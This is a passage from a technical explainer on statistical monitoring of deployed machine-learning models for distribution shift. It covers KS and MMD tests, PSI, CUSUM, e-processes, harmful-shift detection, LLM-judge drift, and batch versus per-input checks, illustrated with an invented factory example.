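Dividing the significance level by the number of tests is stricter than necessary when the scores depend on one another. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, note that a two-class model's scores add up to 1, so the second test repeats the first. Halving the significance level then makes the monitor less sensitive for no benefit. They instead compare random splits of the reference data 100 times to see which p-values arise when nothing has changed, and set the significance level at the value that only 5% of those p-values fall below.

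The paper also proves that, for some label shifts, a classifier with less predictive power gives higher p-values, which makes the shift harder to detect. Its experiments on 21 tabular datasets show the same effect for other shifts. The method cannot detect a shift that leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, however good the classifier is.

The KS test can also be a poor choice when one class is rare. Suppose the share of faulty parts in the factory doubles from 5% to 10%. Only one part in twenty has changed class, so the gap between the score distributions is at most 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.062 for a batch of 500. Yet the number of flagged parts rises from about 25 to about 45, and chance typically moves it by only about five. A chi-squared test, which compares the number of predictions in each class, would easily detect this increase.

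### "Failing Loudly"

Rabanser and colleagues compared many pairings of a reduction method with a statistical test. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), which have ten classes each. They altered the test images by adding noise, by rotating, moving and enlarging them, or by turning them into adversarial examples. In other trials, they removed images of one class or combined two kinds of change. They applied most alterations at several strengths and to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. Batches ranged from 10 to 10,000 images, but only up to 1,000 for MMD because of the computation it requires.

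Separate KS tests on the classifier's scores did best overall. Averaged over all the shifts, their detection rate was 47% with 50 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. KS tests on the raw pixels had rates of 26%, 54% and 72%. MMD worked best with an untrained autoencoder with random weights, detecting 40% of shifts with 50 images and 61% with 1,000. Separate tests did about as well as MMD despite the heavy correction, which surprised the researchers.

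Another popular method trains a new classifier to tell live images from reference images, and raises an alarm if the classifier does better than chance on images it wasn't trained on. The classifier needs many examples to learn from. The method detected only 11% of the shifts with 50 images, but 67% with 10,000.

Detection rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the shift. When the batch contained only zeros and some of them were also rotated, moved and enlarged, the winning method detected the shift every time with just 20 images. It detected weak noise in only 10% of trials, even with 10,000 images. Removing images of one class is a label shift, which Lipton and colleagues designed black-box detection to detect, but with 1,000 images the method detected it in only 40% of trials. Each of the ten classes makes up only about a tenth of the data, so even removing one entirely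 changes the batch rather little.

The share of altered images mattered a great deal. These are the detection rates of the winning method:

| Images altered | Batch of 10 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 24% | 28% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 14% | 52% | 60% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 26% | 61% | 70% | 84% | 86% |

The first row probably makes the method look better than it is, because in the combined shifts a second change affected far more than 10% of the batch.

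The KS formula explains why such batches are hard. If a share δ of the batch is altered and the rest is ordinary, then

F_live(z) = (1 − δ) F_ref(z) + δ F_alt(z)

where F_alt describes the altered images alone. The gap between F_live and F_ref is therefore δ times the gap between F_alt and F_ref, and it can't exceed δ. With 10% altered, the true gap is at most 0.10, however severe the alteration. For a batch of 50, the threshold is 0.19 even without a correction for multiple tests. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection, which judges each image separately, may suit this case better.

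### A faster test for small windows

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) replaces the two-sample test with a count of confident predictions. It measures confidence as 1 minus the entropy of the class scores, so confidence is highest when the model gives nearly all the weight to one class.

Before release, engineers choose ten target shares, called coverages, from 10% upwards. For each coverage, an algorithm uses the reference data to find a confidence threshold that, with 99% probability, at least that share of ordinary inputs will reach. The monitor then takes the latest window of inputs and counts how many reach each threshold. If 80% should reach a threshold and only 65% do, the shortfall is 0.15. The monitor averages the shortfalls over the ten thresholds, counting any surplus as zero, and uses a t-test to decide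 whether the average is above zero.

After fitting, the monitor needs only the ten thresholds and their coverages, not the reference data. In a simulated run with a million reference images, a check took less than half a millisecond, compared with 95 seconds for black-box detection with KS tests.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with three networks. The shifts included noise, rotation, adversarial attacks and two sets of unusual natural images. With 50 images per window, the new method distinguished shifted windows from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.90 on all three networks. On one of them, ResNet50, the KS method scored 0.87 with 50 images and 0.89 with 100, but 0.99 with 500. The new method's advantage in accuracy is thus mainly at small window sizes.

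The monitor counts only shortfalls, so it raises no alarm when new inputs make the model more confident but wrong. Engineers should also check its false alarm rate on harmless windows before relying on the t-test, because the test treats the ten checks on each image as independent evidence even though they all use the same confidence score.

### Where batch tests stand now

Recent comparisons agree that larger batches help, but not on which test is best. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) studies a network trained to classify aerial scenes, whose accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on images from a different collection. It applies tests from two open-source libraries to windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection generally improved with window size. The Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of KS, already did well with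 16 images, while a test based on the Hellinger distance did poorly in small windows. The detection rates count only shifted windows, so they don't show whether a test that detects many shifts also raises many false alarms.

The evidence on MMD is contradictory. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated a gradual increase in people's ages in a 14-column census table. KS tests raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift, but MMD with default settings detected almost nothing. In medical imaging, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) cites a benchmark in which MMD was also less accurate than black-box detection.

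Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*. They first repeated part of the "Failing Loudly" study and got similar figures. KS tests on raw pixels typically needed 50 images to detect added noise when all the images were altered, 200 when half were, and 10,000 when 10% were. They then created artificial drift in a 137.5-million-row table from the online retailer Trendyol. The table had no real outcomes to predict, so they added an artificial label and changed the rule behind it partway through. Each test compared 50 successive blocks of live data, across eleven columns, with a fixed reference.

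The KS tests raised an alarm on every block, including those before the drift, because two columns contained identification numbers that differed between the reference and live data. This difference came from how the researchers had drawn the samples. The gap in these columns was about 0.20, with or without drift, while the real drift produced a gap of about 0.06 in the label column. With 10,000 reference rows and 20,000 live ones, the corrected threshold is only about 0.02, so KS would probably have detected the drift if the researchers had removed the identification numbers. Pullu and colleagues recommend removing such columns or matching the samples, but they did not test either remedy.

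A fast approximation of MMD did much better. Where the drift changed 5% to 10% of all labels, it detected 80% of the affected blocks and raised false alarms on 3% of the others. The researchers had set its threshold using some of the same drift-free blocks, so the 3% may be too low. When the drift changed fewer than 0.6% of the labels, it detected none of the affected blocks, even though each block had about 2.75 million rows. A standard MMD test, run on samples of 3,000 rows, raised false alarms on 98% of the unaffected blocks.

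These results suggest that KS works well for detecting a change in one column and MMD for detecting a change in how columns relate, but sampling and settings can matter more than the choice of test. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) review 44 studies in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* and likewise conclude that engineers should choose and calibrate drift measures for each application.

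### Shifts too small to matter

A test with enough data will flag almost any difference. Rabanser and colleagues found that even the official training and test sets of MNIST, supposedly a random split, differ significantly. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and those in the test set are more open. For the sixes alone, the smallest p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference did not harm the classifier. In another dataset, the reference photographs showed objects from one side and the live photographs showed them from the other. The tests detected this difference too, and accuracy again did not fall.

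MMD has the same property. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) notes that if the kernel registers any difference between the distributions, the test will eventually reject as the samples grow. Large samples also magnify flaws in data collection. *A Proposed Hybrid Effect Size Plus p-Value Criterion* (2021) notes that a slight bias in an experiment's set-up can easily pass for a significant effect.

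A p-value combines the size of a shift with the amount of data, and operators mostly care about the size. Many in industry therefore use the population stability index (PSI) with a fixed cut-off. To compute it, they sort the values into bins and compare the reference share p_j with the live share q_j in each bin j:

PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j) ln(p_j / q_j)

By convention, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.10 means little change, and a PSI of 0.25 or more means that action is needed. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, argues that these limits have no statistical justification, because the error rates they produce depend on the sample sizes and the number of bins. A result that Ba cites implies that, without drift, the average PSI is about (r − 1)(1/n + 1/m) for r bins and samples of size n and m. With ten bins and a very large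 reference sample, this average is 0.18 for a batch of 50 and 0.018 for a batch of 500.

Singh applied PSI to the census table with a cut-off of 0.2 and no drift. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 simulated days with batches of 50, on 12 with batches of 150, and on none with batches of 300. A fixed cut-off avoids alarms about trivial shifts in large batches, but in small batches random variation can trigger false alarms.

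A better remedy is to set a minimum effect size and still allow for sampling error. The ordinary test assumes by default that the two distributions are identical. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the assumption that the distance between them is at most a tolerance ε. The monitor raises an alarm only when the data show that the distance exceeds ε.

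Permutation tests no longer work, because shuffling is valid only if the two sets are interchangeable, and they are not if the distributions may differ by up to ε. Zhou and colleagues instead derive the threshold from a formula for how a rescaled version of MMD varies when the true distance is exactly ε. To choose ε, they suggest measuring the distance between two known datasets. In the factory, these could be photographs taken under two different lamps, provided the classifier performs equally well under both.

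Tolerating a small gap slows detection. Suppose the factory's engineers decide to tolerate a KS gap of up to 0.05. As a rough approximation, they can add 0.05 to the ordinary thresholds, which gives 0.24 for a batch of 50, 0.11 for 500 and 0.065 for 50,000. If a shift then produces a true gap of 0.08, the ordinary threshold falls to that level with a batch of about 300 images, but the new one does so only with about 2,600. At 2,000 parts a day, the factory would wait more than a day instead of about a seventh of a day.

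A tolerance can also hide a serious problem, because it limits how far the data may move rather than how much accuracy may fall. If a new kind of defect appears in 4% of parts, the gap in any score is at most 0.04, so the monitor would normally raise no alarm, however large the batch. But if the classifier gets all of these parts wrong, its error rate rises from 2% to about 6%.

The absence of an alarm does not prove that the shift is within the tolerance, since the batch may be too small to reveal a larger one. Engineers need an equivalence test for that, which *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) describes as reversing the two hypotheses. The test assumes that the difference is at least as large as the tolerance unless the data show otherwise. With a tolerance of 0.05, a batch of 500 images could not show that the difference is smaller, even if the observed gap were zero,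 because sampling error can hide a gap of about 0.06. The factory would need at least 800 images, and more if the observed gap were above zero, as it nearly always is.

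## What changes when the monitor tests continuously?

False alarms add up when a monitor keeps testing at the 5% level. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 tests is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The invented factory, which fills four batches of 500 photographs a day, would run 30 tests in just over a week.

Repeated testing can produce fewer false alarms than the significance level implies. Singh ran daily KS tests on batches of 50 for 30 simulated days without drift and got alarms on an average of 0.4 days, where the 5% level implies at least 1.5. This may be partly because the KS test is conservative when many values are tied, as ages in whole years are. Singh's published counts are the same with and without a Bonferroni correction, although Singh writes that the correction cuts false alarms substantially.

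Testing a growing sample after every new value causes the same problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) computed an ordinary lower confidence bound for an average, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. It kept to that rate when they computed it once, at a fixed sample size. When they recomputed it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

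The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so it doesn't work when that number is unlimited. Engineers can instead give each test a shrinking share of the 5%, such as 6/(π²i²) for test number i, because these shares add up to 1. The hundredth test then has a significance level of about 0.000003, so it would detect a shift only if the shift were large or there were a great deal of data. Such corrections are also stricter than necessary, because successive tests on a growing sample share most of their data.

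### Cumulative sums

Factories had this problem long before machine learning. The **CUSUM** (cumulative sum) chart, which goes back to work by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954, takes values one at a time and keeps a running total of the evidence. Let z_t be how much darker photograph t is than the reference average, in standard deviations. The sum starts at S_0 = 0, and each photograph updates it:

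S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. While the lamp works normally, z_t averages zero and subtracting k pulls S_t back towards zero. If the photographs darken by more than k on average, S_t climbs.

The setting k determines which size of shift the chart detects fastest. In the university lecture *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) says the best choice is half the shift that engineers want to catch. With a smaller k, the chart is better suited to smaller shifts but reacts slowly to large ones. The setting h trades false alarms against delay. Documentation from the software company SAS describes choosing both settings by the average run length, which is the expected number of samples before an alarm. It should be long while the process is on target and short after a shift.

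For independent, normally distributed values and k = 0.5, a standard approximation gives an average of about 340 photographs before a false alarm at h = 4, and about 940 at h = 5. The delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation rises only from about 8 photographs to about 10. At 2,000 photographs a day, h = 5 would still produce about two false alarms a day. Raising h to about 10.3 would reduce that to one every 100 days, and the delay would still be only about 21 photographs.

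Engineers can also start the sum above zero, which would suit a newly installed component. JMP, another statistics package, describes this "head start" as giving an earlier alarm when the process is off target from the beginning, with little effect on false alarms.

The **Page–Hinkley test** is similar, but it uses the average of the values so far instead of a fixed reference average. It also subtracts an allowance at each step and has a threshold for the alarm.

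Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any detector with the same average run length, if engineers know the distributions before and after the change. They rarely know the distribution after it. A long average run length also only limits how often false alarms occur, so a monitor that runs for long enough will eventually raise one.

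### Betting against a low error rate

An **e-process** can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It is a running score of the evidence against a claim, such as "the error rate is at most 2%". The score is never negative, and if the claim is true, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the observer chooses to stop.

The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on errors, at odds that would be fair if the error rate were exactly 2%. If the true rate is 2% or lower, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, so a large profit is evidence that the rate is above 2%.

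Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, multiply the score after each labelled outcome by

1 + λ(z − ε)

where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, ε is the tolerated error rate and λ is the size of the bet. With ε = 0.02 and λ = 4.08, an error multiplies the score by 5 and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.918. At an error rate of 2%, the expected factor is

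0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1

At a lower error rate it is below 1.

The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/α, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below α. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. If the score reached 20 in more than 5% of cases while the claim was true, a gambler who stopped as soon as it did would have an expected score above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which contradicts the definition. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds however long the monitor runs and however often someone looks at the score.

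If the factory's true error rate has risen to 10%, the logarithm of the score grows by an average of 0.1 × ln 5 + 0.9 × ln 0.918, or about 0.084, per outcome. At that rate, it reaches the threshold of ln 20, about 3.0, after roughly 36 outcomes. The exact average is about 43, because the score rises in jumps and usually ends well above 20. Half of all runs reach the threshold within about 32 outcomes. Two errors in the first four outcomes are enough for an alarm, as are three in the first 24 or four in the first 44.

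All these outcomes need labels. If inspectors re-examined 40 randomly chosen parts a day, the alarm would come after about a day.

The factors 5 and 0.918 come from betting on one alternative, an error rate of 10%. They are the ratios 0.10/0.02 and 0.90/0.98, the probability of each outcome at a 10% error rate divided by its probability at 2%. If the error rate only doubles to 4%, the score tends to shrink, and the monitor will probably never raise an alarm. The score tends to grow only when the error rate exceeds about 5%. Timans and colleagues therefore adjust λ as outcomes arrive. The guarantee still holds as long as each bet depends only on earlier outcomes.

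### When the change comes late

The score also tends to shrink while the component works well. At an error rate of 2%, the score's logarithm falls by about 0.051 per outcome on average. After 500 outcomes at that rate, it has fallen by about 26, and the score must recover from this drop before it can reach 20. Timans and colleagues show more generally that the delay grows when the shift comes later. They shorten the delay by using only recent outcomes, but warn that this makes false alarms more likely.

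Shin and colleagues describe two other remedies. The first resets the score to 1 before the next bet whenever it has fallen below 1, as CUSUM does with its sum. The alarm threshold then guarantees only an average run length. With a threshold of 10,000, the monitor processes an average of at least 10,000 outcomes before a false alarm. The second remedy starts a new score at every outcome and divides the original unit of money among the scores. For example, the score that starts at outcome n can receive 1/(n(n + 1)). These shares add up to 1, so the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm still holds, but scores that start later need more evidence to raise an alarm.

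Rough estimates for the factory's bet, ignoring the jumps past the threshold, show how much this matters:

| Scheme | Guarantee while the error rate is at most 2% | Delay if it rises to 10% after 500 outcomes | Delay if it rises after 10,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score, alarm at 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 340 outcomes | 6,100 outcomes |
| New score at every outcome, alarm at a total of 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 180 | 250 |
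| Reset to 1, alarm at 10,000 | At least 10,000 outcomes before a false alarm, on average | 110 | 110 |

At 40 labelled parts a day, collecting 6,100 outcomes would take five months. A single score is therefore a poor choice for a component that will probably work well for a long time before it fails.

In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) tested a monitor that starts a new score at every outcome. It tracks where each true value falls within the range the model predicted, and raises an alarm if that pattern changes. Farran ran it on 10,000 artificial streams, each with 2,500 values before the drift and 2,500 after. The monitor raised a false alarm before the drift in 3.8% of streams, within its 5% limit. Page–Hinkley, with the default settings of a popular software library, raised one in 99.6%.

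E-processes didn't always do better in the comparison. ADWIN, a detector that compares older and newer values in a window of varying length, raised false alarms in only 0.9% of streams. It also detected an abrupt drift after 27 values on average, compared with 77 for Farran's monitor, and a drift that began in a small part of the input space after 115 values, compared with 1,919. However, ADWIN has no guarantee for unlimited monitoring, so its false alarm rate could be higher on a longer stream. Farran's monitor learns how to bet from past values, so it is slow to learn a new pattern after a long stable period. It can also raise an alarm when the model's predictions become better calibrated.

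The 5% limit applies only up to the first alarm. *What Changed?* (2026) explains that engineers who restart a monitor after each alarm must divide the permitted error among the runs. The factory could allow 2.5% for the first run, 1.25% for the second and so on, which keeps the total below 5%. Each halving doubles the alarm threshold but adds only about eight outcomes to the delay in the 10% example.

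### Raising an alarm only for harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should raise an alarm only for harmful shifts. Their method compares two error rates and allows for the uncertainty in both:

1. Before release, use labelled reference data to compute an upper confidence bound U on the component's normal error rate.
2. Choose a tolerance for the increase in the error rate.
3. After each labelled outcome in operation, compute a lower confidence bound L on the average error rate since monitoring began. This bound must hold at all times at once, and a betting score can supply it.
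4. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

If U has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, and L has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds regardless of whether the inputs, the labels or the rule linking them have changed. The method also works for other measures of loss that have a fixed upper limit.

In the first step, the value of U depends heavily on how it is calculated. If the factory's classifier gets 20 of 1,000 reference parts wrong, a simple bound called Hoeffding's inequality puts U at about 6.3%, about three times the measured rate. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes gives about 3.1%. With the exact calculation and a tolerance of one percentage point, the monitor would raise an alarm only when L exceeded 4.1%.

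Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean handwritten digits, then gave it blurred digits, shifted digits and digits with a zigzag drawn across them. They ran the monitor 50 times on each kind, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Only shifting the digits was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest change to a person. In a second test, on colour photographs, the predictor returned a set of possible labels, and a set without the correct label counted as an error. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of five percentage points.

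They also tried an e-process that looks for any change in the data. In simulations, its scores behaved similarly under slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift, even though it used the true labels. When a harmful shift was present from the first input, the scores did not grow, because the data never changed during monitoring.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's own method can miss a recent failure because L refers to the average error rate since monitoring began, which a long good record keeps low. If the factory has 10,000 labelled outcomes at an error rate of 2% and the rate then jumps to 10%, the average passes 4.1% only after about 3,600 more outcomes. They suggest starting a new test at every time step, which again replaces the limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm with a guaranteed average run length. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops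 the idea of detecting a harmful change as it happens and shows that the expected delay shrinks as the harm grows.

Inspectors must still supply labels, although later methods relax this requirement. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer labels, and *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) presents one that needs none.

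### When the source of the labels drifts

Operators of products built on large language models often use a second language model, the judge, to score the answers. The judge's scores take the place of labels. If they fall, the product may have become worse, or the judge may have become stricter because its provider updated it without notice.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes with an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have already scored. After every fifth item from the product, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor, and an e-process tracks the gap between the judge's score and the human score. A change in the product cannot affect this gap, because the anchors and their human scores stay the same. A second e-process tracks the judge's scores for the product's new answers and raises an alarm only when they fall.

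If only the second e-process raises an alarm, the verdict is product drift. If the anchor e-process raises one, the verdict is judge drift, unless the product alarm came more than a set number of items earlier. This number is called the guard window, and it is needed because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores and may trigger the product alarm first.

Li tested the method on two public collections, one of assistant answers and one of summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with any change at item 300, and Li ran 60 streams per condition. The two real changes to the judge were a new model version that gave slightly higher scores and a stricter scoring prompt for the same model. The e-process had a permitted false alarm probability of 10%. Li compared it with a calibrated Page–Hinkley test and a rolling z-test. After every new anchor score, the z-test compares the average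 gap in the latest window with its normal value at the 5% level. Li describes this z-test as standard industry practice.

The first figure in each cell below is for assistant answers and the second for summaries:

| Detector on the anchor scores | Streams without drift with a false alarm | New version detected | Stricter prompt detected | Median delay for the stricter prompt, in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
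| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% | 138 / 72 |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% | 530 / 248 |
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% | 370 / 205 |

The z-test was fastest, but it also raised alarms on most streams without drift, so its alarms are weak evidence of drift. In the streams where the judge changed, 16 of its 60 alarms for assistant answers came before the change. Page–Hinkley did far better on false alarms here than in Farran's test because Li set its threshold using 60 separate streams without drift. Its poor results in Farran's test therefore reflect the default settings more than the method. The e-process needed no such calibration streams, but it did need human scores for the anchors.

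Identifying the cause was harder than detecting a change. The method never attributed the effect of the new judge version to the product, but that was an easy case because the new version raised scores and the alarm responds only to falling ones. The stricter prompt was harder. With a guard window of 50 items, the method wrongly attributed the prompt's effect to the product in 29 of 120 streams of assistant answers and 5 of 120 streams of summaries. With a window of 300 items, these fell to 10 and zero. The number of anchors also mattered. When Li used 50 anchors instead of 200 and scored one every 20 items, the method attributed an artificial change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 streams of assistant answers.

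The product had also become worse in half of the 120 streams. Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict in those streams, because a changed judge makes the product alarm unreliable. An operator who stops at that verdict would miss a real fall in quality, so someone has to check the product again once the judge is trustworthy. Even with an unchanged judge, the method identified a fall in the product's quality in only 41 of 60 streams of assistant answers, compared with 56 of 60 streams of summaries.

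The anchors can also go out of date if people's standards change. Because the method pools all topics, it is less sensitive to a judge that changes on only one of them. The whole setup costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item. Every change in the tests came at item 300, after only about 60 anchor scores. Because Li's scores do not restart, a change in the judge after months of stable service could take much longer to detect.

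## When should a monitor check each input, a batch, or both?

A sample-wise check can stop a prediction before anyone uses it. In the invented factory, the controller can send one doubtful part to the inspector and let the rest through. A batch-wise alarm comes after 500 parts have passed, too late to stop those predictions. But it can justify cleaning the lamp, retraining the classifier or taking it out of service, which a single odd photograph rarely does. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, which applies factory control charts to hospital software, recommends that a hospital investigate the root cause of such an alarm before deciding on a correction.

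The two kinds of check are the same when the batch contains one input. Rabanser and colleagues note that detecting a shift from a single live example is anomaly detection. Larger batches make weak, widespread changes easier to detect but can make strong, isolated ones harder.

### A faded lamp and a stray glove

Suppose the factory's monitor gives every photograph an anomaly score, and the scores of ordinary photographs follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

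In one case, the lamp fades a little and every score rises by 0.2. A single score then separates new photographs from old ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.56, and a threshold that used to reject 1% of photographs rejects 1.7%. But the mean of 500 ordinary scores has a standard error of 1/√500, or 0.045, so a rise of 0.2 puts the mean 4.5 standard errors above its usual value. A monitor that raises an alarm at 1.645 standard errors (a one-sided test at the 5% level) would detect the faded lamp in more than 99% of batches of 500, but in only about 41% of batches of 50.

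In the opposite case, the lamp is fine but a glove lies on the belt, and one photograph in 500 scores 5. A per-input threshold of 4 catches it, but the batch mean moves by only 5/500, or 0.01, which is less than a quarter of the standard error. If scores were normally distributed, ordinary photographs would cross the per-input threshold about once in 16 days. Real scores often have more extreme values, so engineers should set the threshold from reference data.

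One model covers both cases. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes data in which a share ε of the values comes from a different distribution and the rest are ordinary. If the changed scores are higher by τ standard deviations, then

expected shift of the mean, in standard errors = √n × ε × τ

The faded lamp has ε = 1 and τ = 0.2, and the glove has ε = 1/500 and τ = 5. A batch would need about eight gloves for the mean to be more likely than not to cross its limit.

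The formula assumes that the scores are independent, which is often false for camera images. If the factory photographed each part ten times, 500 photographs would contain little more information than one photograph of each of the 50 parts, and the faded lamp would move the mean by only about 1.4 standard errors. Video frames from one aircraft landing are also correlated, so a batch test may need frames from many landings.

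### Building a batch test from per-input scores

A monitor that already scores each input can test the batch without measuring anything else. The simplest way is to count rejections, but this discards information in the scores. When the lamp fades, the expected number of photographs above the 1% threshold rises from 5 to about 8, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. Counting photographs above the median score works better, with a shift of 3.5 standard deviations, and averaging the scores gives a shift of 4.5.

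Many anomaly scores have no natural scale. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how to convert any of them into a p-value. Engineers set aside n reference inputs that they did not use to build the scoring method. For a live input,

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1)

If 99 of 9,999 reference photographs score at least as high as the new one, p is 0.01. The monitor then combines the p-values of the whole batch, and the best way to do so depends on the kind of change:

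- **Fisher's method** computes −2 Σ ln p and raises an alarm if the total is too large. It suits many weak signals, such as the faded lamp.
- **The Simes method** sorts the m p-values and raises an alarm if, for any i, the i-th smallest is at most 0.05 × i/m. It suits a few strong signals, such as the glove.
- **Higher criticism**, from *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, suits signals that are both rare and fairly weak. At each of many thresholds, it compares the number of p-values below the threshold with the number expected by chance, and it uses the largest excess.

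The Simes method needs a large reference sample to detect one glove. In a batch of 500, the glove's p-value must be at most 0.05/500, or 0.0001. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of reference photographs, so no single object could trigger the alarm with fewer than 9,999 photographs.

Fisher's method has a different problem, which is that all the p-values in a batch depend on the same reference sample. If that sample happens to contain unusually low scores, every live input looks a little too extreme. Bates and colleagues prove that a nominal 5% false alarm rate becomes about 20.5% when the batch is three times as large as the reference sample. Their formula gives 12% when the two are the same size, and 5.4% for a batch of 500 with 10,000 reference inputs.

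These rates are averages over many possible reference samples, but a factory has only one and uses it for every batch. When the batch and the reference sample are the same size, the theorem implies that about one factory in six would have a false alarm rate of 26% or more. Bates and colleagues offer a corrected threshold, which corrects the average rate, and stricter p-values, which limit the rate for most individual users but make the test somewhat less sensitive.

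The false alarm rate rises if engineers try several scores and tests on the live batch and keep whichever gives the clearest alarm, as Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2023) show in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*. Their method chooses the score and test automatically, and sets aside part of the reference data for that choice. It also estimates a minimum number of outliers without having to identify them. On batches of 10,000 particle collisions, it gave much more informative results than a standard procedure for picking out individual outliers. A factory could use such an estimate to decide whether to re-inspect a whole batch.

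### What an average hides

Averaging cancels random variation, but it can also cancel or dilute the problem, as "Failing Loudly" illustrated with its tests on partly altered batches. Here are three more invented changes to the factory's scores, again with batches of 500. The numbers are expected shifts, measured in standard errors, and the alarm limit is still 1.645.

| Change | Shift in the batch mean | Better check | Shift in that check |
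|---|---|---|---|
| Parts from one supplier, 5% of the total, score 1 higher | 1.1 | Mean of that supplier's 25 parts | 5.0 |
| Twenty consecutive parts score 1.5 higher | 1.3 | Mean of the latest 20 parts | 6.7 |
| Half the parts score 0.5 higher and half score 0.5 lower | 0 | Variance of all 500 scores | about 4 |

**Small subgroups** matter most where accuracy differs between them. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, trained a network to find tumour cells in tissue images from five hospitals. It was 86% accurate overall, but 76% at one hospital and 93% at another. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, warns that stable overall figures can hide drift within vulnerable groups. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends choosing the groups in advance and splitting the results by scanner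 manufacturer and image quality as well as by age and other illnesses.

Each group needs its own test, which raises the limit for an alarm. With 20 suppliers, a Bonferroni correction would raise it from 1.6 to 2.8 standard errors, still well below the 5.0 in the table. A supplier of only 1% of the parts would contribute five per batch. The same rise in its scores would then be 2.2 standard errors, below the new limit, so the monitor would have to combine that supplier's scores over several batches.

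Mixing groups can also cause false alarms. If the factory makes small brackets in the morning and large ones in the afternoon, no batch will resemble a reference sample that contains both, even though every part is ordinary. Engineers can keep a separate reference sample for each product. They could instead make each batch cover a full day, but a fault that began in the morning would then go unnoticed until evening.

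Detecting shifts that cancel each other out requires testing more than the average. Magnani and colleagues show that averaging the conformal p-values is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two samples. According to DataEval, this test misses a change in spread if the median stays the same. Scores can also become too similar. If the factory's camera froze on one ordinary photograph, every score would be normal and the mean might be too, but the variance would fall to zero.

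Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested pooled single-input scores on ImageNet. They measured the network's confidence in each image in two ways and used a t-test to compare the window's average with the reference average. On ResNet50, with windows of 1,000 images, the two versions reached AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90, while KS tests on the class scores were almost perfect. The t-test can detect only a change in average confidence, whereas KS tests can detect other changes in the distribution. This difference may not explain the whole gap, because the KS tests also used far more numbers.

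### Shifts with no unusual inputs

In some shifts, no single input is unusual. For example, a clinic might begin to serve mainly one of the patient groups in the reference data. Every new image would still resemble some of the reference images, so a per-input threshold would not detect the shift.

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated such changes with about 130,000 retinal images. Their network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. It detected between 50% and 79% of the cases that needed referral, depending on the patients' ethnicity, so a change in the mix of patients could do real harm.

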